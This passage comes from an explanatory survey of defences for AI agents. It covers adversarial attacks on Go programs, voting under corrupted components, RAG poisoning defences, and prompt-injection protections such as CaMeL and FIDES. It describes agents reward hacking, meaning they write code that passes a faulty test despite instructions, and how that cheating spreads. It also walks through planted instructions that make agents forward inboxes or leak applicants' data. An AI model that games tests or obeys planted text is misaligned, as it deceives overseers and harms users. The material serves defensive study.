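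In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later networks and tried two new ones. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they built a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the flaw came from KataGo's type of network. The table gives the win rates of adversaries they trained separately against each repaired program. The figure for 65,536 positions in the first row comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary.

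| Repair | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. People see only subtle differences between the versions and can defend against each about equally well, but training KataGo on some versions did not protect it against others. Tseng and colleagues also found a new flaw in the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited this flaw won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

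The repairs did increase the computing power needed for attacks. They also worked well against any adversary that didn't change its strategy, so the difficulty is defending against attacks that nobody has tried yet. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually close the gap.

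No repair published since 2024 appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary. KataGo's current networks have had more training on attack positions than the networks in the table, so the table's win rates may not apply to them.

### What more search can and cannot fix

More search often helps in Go. After the nine rounds of training, one new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. A deeper search can reach positions where the capture is close enough for the value network to recognise, so the network's error disappears. It can also reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner and no estimate is needed.

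Search does much less when the network makes the same mistake throughout the part of the tree that the search explores. Suppose every estimate is too high by 0.4, with independent random errors of about 0.3 on top. The typical error in the average of N estimates is then

0.4 ± 0.3 / √N

After 10,000 positions, the random error has shrunk to 0.003, but the average is still 0.4 too high. The ring attack works similarly because the network misjudges the ring in nearly every position until just before the capture.

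Best-of-n selection has no final result, like the end of a game, to correct the critic's errors. If only the critic scores the drafts, writing more of them adds no independent evidence about which are good, so beyond some point it mainly adds chances to select a draft the critic overrates. A larger search is safer when something other than the critic can check the answer, such as a program's tests or the company's own record of what it ordered.

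Even in Go, nobody can calculate in advance how much search a position needs. Some older methods have guarantees. For example, the route-finding algorithm A* returns a shortest route if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. KataGo's value network meets no such condition, and a correct 99% estimate looks the same as one that is about to collapse.

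## Redundancy and how faults spread

A system that cannot verify one component's output can run several components and take the majority answer. More search with a single critic repeats that critic's mistakes, but a majority vote can override a badly wrong component as long as most of the others do not share its fault.

### How many corrupted votes a majority survives

Suppose nine models check whether an invoice matches the order. Seven answer that it does not, and two answer that it does. Let a be the number of votes for the winner, b the number for the runner-up and k the number of votes an attacker can change. The attacker does the most damage by moving all k votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner survives if

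a − k > b + k

A majority decision holds after k corrupted models switch sides only if its lead is greater than 2k. Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2 to reject an invoice. If two of the seven are corrupted and switch sides, the result is 5 to 4, and the system still rejects the invoice. If three switch, the result is 4 to 5, and the system pays it.

The condition holds whatever the corrupted models output, so it also covers adaptive attacks. However, k, the number of changed votes, is hard to know. If all nine models read the same planted email, one attack can change all nine votes. A designer therefore needs a reason to believe that no single attack can reach many of the models.

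### RobustRAG

A system can also take a vote across retrieved passages. In an ordinary retrieval system, the model reads all the passages in one prompt, and a single planted passage can decide the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately for each passage or small group of passages, and can reply "I don't know". The software then combines the answers.

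For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a simple vote. Open questions are harder, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, and each answer can add only one to a keyword's count. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

min(0.2n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a false name from a single poisoned passage drops out. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, so that no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

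#### What the certificate proves

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can get k planted passages into the top ten. These push out the lowest-ranked genuine passages but do not affect the answers the model gives from the others. If three of the ten are planted and the answers from the other seven split 6 to 1, the planted passages can raise the runner-up to at most 4. The winner's lead among the untouched passages therefore has to exceed k, rather than 2k, for its answer to stand.

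The keyword version needs a longer check. Some keywords have counts high enough that they always survive, and others have counts too low to survive even with k extra votes. The attacker can control only whether the ones in between survive. A certification program tries every combination of these borderline keywords, has the model answer from each, and certifies the question only if every answer is correct. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as uncertified.

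The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, one of them planted. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack, ordinary system | Accuracy without an attack, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

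A certified accuracy of 34% means that no planted passage could make the system miss the right answer on those 34 questions, so it is a lower limit. Under two real attacks, RobustRAG answered 64% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly, so the best possible attack would leave its accuracy between 34% and 64%. The same attacks made RobustRAG give the attacker's answer in 11% to 12% of cases, compared with 76% to 97% for the ordinary system.

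Computing the certificate requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so it can measure the defence on test questions but cannot show whether an answer given to a user is safe. The certificate also depends on the retriever keeping k small. When half of the ten passages were corrupt, certified accuracy fell to zero. The original PoisonedRAG attack filled nearly all the places in the prompt, too many for any vote among passages to overcome.

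#### The cost on questions that need several documents

Isolation prevents the model from combining passages. Suppose the order gives a unit price and the contract gives a discount for large quantities. A model that sees only one of them cannot work out what the company owes, so the correct total may get no votes. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to later work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. Larger groups help, but ten passages in groups of three produce only four votes, and one planted passage corrupts a quarter of them.

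*TrustRAG* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, measured how RobustRAG affects accuracy when nobody is attacking. With the Mistral Nemo model, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 69% to 57%. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one document, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 54%.

RobustRAG did make attacks less successful in the same tests. When one in every five retrieved passages was poisoned, attacks succeeded on 9% of Natural Questions questions, compared with 51% without a defence. When two in five were poisoned, they succeeded on 45%, compared with 62%. The defence can fail even when most passages are genuine, because genuine passages often lack the answer, while an attacker makes sure that every planted passage contains one.

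These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to RobustRAG. They used five passages by default, and with n at most 5, RobustRAG's original settings never put the keyword threshold above 1. If the testers kept those settings, every keyword survived, including the attacker's. But newer attacks also do better against this kind of defence. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single planted document succeeded against a defence built on RobustRAG's design on 20% to 43% of questions, depending on the question set.

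Later defences try to use more information about the sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) takes weighted samples from up to 50 documents to rely more on trustworthy ones. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rankings and dates because attackers can manipulate them.

### Prevented and introduced answers

A defence changes the answers to many questions and makes some of them worse. Dahal and Xiong therefore compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. They counted how many of the attacker's answers the defence prevented and how many new ones it introduced.

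One of the defences was their version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and has the model compare the rest with information from its training. They tested it on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. Without the defence, 60 responses contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these but introduced the attacker's answer into 20 other responses, so the total stayed at 60.

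Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. String matching had counted those mentions as successes for the attacker, and TrustRAG leads the model to write long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on ordinary questions. With these corrections, the apparent gain of zero becomes a gain of about ten questions.

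The filter still did harm in six confirmed cases, where the model accepted the false answer only after filtering, and a count of prevented attacks would leave these out. The filter may have removed genuine passages that had kept the model from accepting the false answer. Its effect on ordinary accuracy is also unclear, because the language model that graded the answers gave no clear verdict on 147 of 200 TrustRAG responses to clean HotpotQA questions.

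Dahal and Xiong also tested keyword voting adapted from RobustRAG. With one poisoned passage, it reduced answers endorsing the false claim from 42 to 20 on Natural Questions, but only from 35 to 34 on HotpotQA. The difference is consistent with isolating passages working poorly on questions that need several documents, although five passages may again have been too few for the vote.

#### A detector that lost its point of comparison

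Another defence in the same study looked for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores. Dahal and Xiong set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of clean questions. The detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA cases in which the attack had worked with one poisoned passage, but none of the 96 in which it had worked with five.

A single planted passage matches the question much better than the genuine passages around it, which creates a gap between their scores. The system retrieves only five passages, so five planted ones replace every genuine one, and the gap disappears because their scores are all similarly high. Loosening the detector's threshold until it flagged 20% of clean questions barely helped, and it still caught at most four of the 96 cases.

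The detector therefore fails for much the same reason as a vote. Both judge each passage against the others, so an attacker who supplies most of the retrieved passages also determines what counts as normal. This takes little extra effort, since the attacker needs to add only four more passages per question to HotpotQA's collection of 5.2 million.

### Do separate components fail separately?

Voting reduces ordinary errors only if the voters make different mistakes. Software engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and the versions vote on each result. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

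*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, is the classic test of that assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

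The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. If their failures were independent, the probability that two or more would fail on the same input would be

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. The measured failure rates give about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

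About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also had faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

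Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that the result came from a single application. Supporters of the technique criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

#### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used the same specification, three programming languages and models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs in all three languages and from several of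 the agent systems contained the same geometrical mistake. However, none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the 200 tests failed later.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so voting mostly protected against one very bad program. It protected much less against the mistake that many programs shared, and nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

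Other evidence on language models is less favourable to voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement it would give if the programs failed independently. Mixing models helped most, but no combination beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

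Shared errors limit how much a vote can improve accuracy. If three models are each wrong on 10% of invoices and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on less than 3%, as in the opening section's example. If half of each model's errors come from invoices that mislead all three, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%, and adding more models with the same weakness cannot bring that below 5%.

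Buying models from different companies may not remove the errors they share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that errors overlap more as models become more capable. An attacker can also search for shared errors, and many injection attacks already transfer from one company's model to another's.

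### How cheating spreads among agents

Even components that start with different faults can pick up faults from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models. Reward hacking here means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments covered about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

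Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests checked for a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

When agents worked alone in Vaid's experiment, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. The record automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

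The record gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the method is allowed, and the sign seems to matter a great deal. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Among agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with four of 68 when the instructions lacked that sentence.

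A checker can keep a bad result out of the final product while other agents still learn from it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, where 172 agents then saw them, and 59 of those agents cheated too.

#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

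The amount of cheating depended heavily on the problem. On the second problem, none of the agents cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, even though each network contained a planted cheater. The network results therefore show that cheating can spread widely from one agent, but they are weak evidence of how often it will.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

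The network experiments and most of the others used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The first cheat was usually planted, which makes the results less informative about how often cheating starts by itself, but the setup closely matches an attack in which someone controls one member of a team.

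The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which fraudulent proofs spread within a large research team of AI agents through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

### Panels whose members see one another's work

Vaid's results suggest that a panel can do worse than a single agent if its members see one another's work too early. Suppose nine agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, as in the first experiment. If they work separately, the chance that five or more cheat is about 0.02%. However, the chance that at least one cheats is

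1 − 0.93⁹ = 48%

If the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the others, and 94% of them copy it, the majority will almost certainly cheat in the next round. The panel would then go wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 7% for a single agent. Panels that review invoices might behave quite differently from panels that write code, but the danger is greatest when members treat an accepted answer as a good example.

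The voting condition also stops being useful in such a panel. An attacker who corrupts one of nine members directly controls one vote, which the others would normally outvote. But if seven honest members copy the corrupted one, k is 8. The number of members an attacker has broken into is therefore a poor guide to how many votes the attacker can change.

Agents can still benefit from sharing their work, since an honest member may notice something the others missed. It is safer to collect every member's answer before showing any of them, and to discuss disagreements only afterwards. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would also stop the spread, though agents would at least no longer see them as examples.

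## Limiting what an untrusted component can cause

A vote fails once an attacker controls enough of the voters. Another approach is to assume that some component will fail and to limit what it can do. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. In the invoice assistant, the part that reads suppliers' emails doesn't need to make payments, and the part that makes payments only needs to pay suppliers the company already has on file.

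Progent, a 2025 system, applies least privilege to AI agents. Ordinary code checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and blocks calls that break them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that when Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, attacks succeeded in 1.0% of test scenarios, down from 39.9% without it. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

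A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so attackers can try to trick it into doing so. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested this with planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step. In their tests, which used a small open model, standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of scenarios without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adapted attack succeeded in 2.6% with it. They suspect that the disguise also made the text less persuasive to the agent, so the attack may simply have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, a larger drop than in the developers' tests.

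Rules about tools and inputs also don't account for what led to an action. The invoice assistant has to be able to make payments, and these rules treat a payment the same way whether it resulted from the employee's request or a line in a supplier's email.

### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control closes that gap by keeping track of where data came from. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps. Software labels each piece of data that enters the system, carries the labels over to anything the system derives from it, and checks them before each tool call. An integrity label records who could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. If the system produces z from x and y, then

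writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When software combines two sources, anyone who could have influenced either source could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. This limit on readers prevents accidental leaks as well as theft. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, has written to ask about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco on its own.

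Many systems use two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and refuse any important action that untrusted data has influenced. This rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the model has read one supplier's email, all its later output is untrusted, including its tool calls, so the software must refuse every payment the model requests. The more useful designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

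### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through the example of a user asking the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

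One model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which amounts to this:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, a named slot that the program can use without the planner seeing the contents. An interpreter, ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records which variables depend on which data. It also checks a policy before every tool call. In this example, the policy always lets the program fetch an email but lets it send one only to a trusted address.

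Suppose the latest email comes from an attacker and contains a command to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only output text. No line of the program forwards the inbox, and the planner finished writing the program before any model read the email.

The attacker would do better to make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's 2023 proposal, which had the two models but no labels. In CaMeL, the address inherits the email's untrusted label. If the address isn't already trusted under the user's policy, the interpreter can prompt the user before sending anything.

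### CaMeL's results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a much less favourable result from running CaMeL's released code through an adapter on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The adapter or the choice of model may explain much of the gap, since CaMeL depends on a planner that can write a correct program without seeing the data.

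Running two models also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. *AgentSys* (2026) measured total use with a smaller model and found that CaMeL needed 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million for Progent.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which hides less from the planner. The planner chooses one step at a time and sees trusted results directly. FIDES moves a result into a variable only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner can see the dates and amounts but not the subject lines, which outsiders can write. The planner can send questions about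 the hidden text to a quarantined model. It can also open the variable and read the text, but its later tool calls then count as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The security therefore comes from the checks, and the variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

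| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The averages are about 84%, 42% and 50%, so FIDES recovered only a small part of the drop the checks caused. A better model helped, as FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

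The count of zero successful attacks also depends on how Costa and colleagues classified the results. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the policies on, but the researchers reclassified all three after reading the records. Across all the agents, the cases they reclassified included Slack messages that the attacker had requested and the policy permitted. No attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still cause some actions that it allowed.

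Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI also has experimental support for it. Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. A separate critic model receives only the metadata of each action the browsing agent proposes, and vetoes actions that don't fit the user's goal. Google Cloud describes this critic as partly inspired by CaMeL. Because the critic relies on a model's judgement, it does not give the same kind of guarantee, but Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task.

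### Simpler designs

Many applications don't need a full system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The designs differ in how much an attacker can still influence.

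| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
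| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside data only through variables, and a quarantined model reads it | Change the value of a variable |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply, if it is in the retrieved data |

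In one example of map-reduce, an agent must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email the information to the accounts department. If a malicious file contains instructions to send other files to the attacker, an ordinary agent might follow them. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, the malicious file can at most be misclassified as an invoice. An attacker who can plant files could get the same result with a fake invoice.

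Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present ten case studies but no measured success rates. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents that can do less.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of the tools. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may affect which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. In the notation of the section on injected instructions, where s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request and d is the data that the tools return,

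P(a | s, u, d) = 0

for every tool call a that the plan does not contain, whatever the attacker writes in d. Training a model can make this probability small, but here it is exactly zero, because the interpreter runs nothing outside the plan.

The guarantee gives much less protection to the values inside a permitted action. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT*, a planted instruction that reaches the quarantined model "can only alter the value bound to a variable", but a wrong value may be all an attacker wants. In the flight example, the plan would be to search for flights, have the quarantined model pick out the cheapest refundable one, and book it. Any of the five corrupted parts in that example, including the false refund terms, could produce the wrong booking without breaking this plan. The plan would still stop the seller from making the agent book a second flight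 or email the traveller's passport details to a stranger.

A policy can protect some data values more easily than others. The invoice assistant could refuse to pay any account number that isn't in the company's own supplier records, so an email announcing new bank details couldn't redirect a payment. The amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the supplier's invoice, which is untrusted. Accepting untrusted amounts would let an inflated one through, but a policy that rejected them would block almost every payment.

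Other harms fall outside the guarantee. A planted document can produce a misleading summary, a problem CaMeL's developers explicitly chose not to address. Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If an agent emails an outsider only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the outsider learns something from the email's arrival, even if it contains no confidential text. Costa and colleagues' proof covers direct copying of secret data but not this kind of inference, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

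The trusted core, meaning the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, also includes more than the interpreter. Costa and colleagues assume that the models, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned tool description like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated would therefore reach the planner as trusted text, and a planner with a backdoor could write a harmful plan for an innocent request. The labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if a user copies an attacker's text from a web page into the request.

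#### When agents pass work to one another

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the data as untrusted, but it put the summary into a request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as if a user had written it. The planner added the email to its plan, and the applicants' data went to both the colleague and the attacker.

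Each agent followed its own plan, but the label was lost between them because the request was ordinary text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knows about the remaining gap can target it. Separating the channels also lowered the share of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

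### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works well if the user can specify the task in advance, but for many tasks the agent has to read something before anyone can know what to do. Costa and colleagues' example is checking three emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar. They classify about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of its office tasks.

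FIDES can handle the calendar task by restricting the quarantined model's answer. The planner only needs to know whether there is a meeting request, so the software forces the answer to be yes or no. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so an attacker controls at most one bit here, and would control at most three if the planner offered eight options. The attacker can still cause a false yes and invent the meeting's details, but can't send the planner a new instruction in a single bit.

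Some tasks can't be reduced to a short list of options. Several of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because a genuine bill and a planted one both come from outside and so get the same label.

Newer benchmarks contain more of these tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 open-ended tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains instructions it should follow. Nearly all the defences that looked close to perfect on older benchmarks struggled on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) counts only 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, and notes that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model, so its attack success rate of zero there means little.

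Better planning may recover some of the loss. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a system called Data Flow Control, using the open model Qwen3 235B, completed 61% of AgentDyn's tasks, and no attacks succeeded. When the system blocks an action, it sends the agent the rule that the action broke, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the task. This feedback raised the completion rate by 6.5 percentage points, while a message to try again did not help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise found that a planner that was given the policies completed more tasks, and needed less human approval, than earlier planners that were held to the same policies without being given them.

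### Who writes the policies

Deciding which data is trustworthy and which actions it may influence takes a lot of work. For each outside tool, Microsoft's gateway needs a description of the format of the tool's results, a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and a policy. CaMeL's poor result on AgentDyn is partly a policy problem. AutoDojo leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each setting. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, writes that he has enough trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them.

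Labels are easy to get wrong in either direction. In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so one omission can silently undo the protection. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work. GitHub's server labels everything in a private code repository as trusted. This is convenient, but it gives an attacker who gets a file into the repository a trusted channel to the agent.

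Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT helps with the separate problem of finding out too late that a plan breaks a policy. It converts the planner's program into a map of every path the program could take and checks each path against the rules before any tool runs. One rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan fails, the checker returns the path that broke the rule and the planner tries again. The check can reject some safe plans, and someone still has to choose the rules.

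### How well people judge approval requests

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, most of these systems ask the user. In the email example, the user's approval is the last barrier between the attacker's false address and the reminder. Evidence from coding agents suggests that this barrier is weak.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. In a test of dangerous commands that Hyrax summarises, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over the session. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making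 the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The classifier may also do worse against attackers who adapt to it, as other filters have.

Fatigue has consequences outside tests too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a script shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

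Fewer, more informative requests would probably help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. A CaMeL program would suit this kind of review because it is written before the agent reads anything untrusted. But the program for the email task would show only that the reminder goes to whatever address the quarantined model finds. The user would have to check the address separately, once the interpreter had it, against some other record of Bob's address.

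## Checking results instead of trusting components

Comparing Bob's address with a separate record protects the user even if an attacker controls the model that found the address. More generally, if a small trusted core can check a result, the system does not have to trust the component that produced it. This helps most when checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a 20-digit number by hand could take years, while multiplying them to check the answer takes a few minutes.

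### Certifying algorithms

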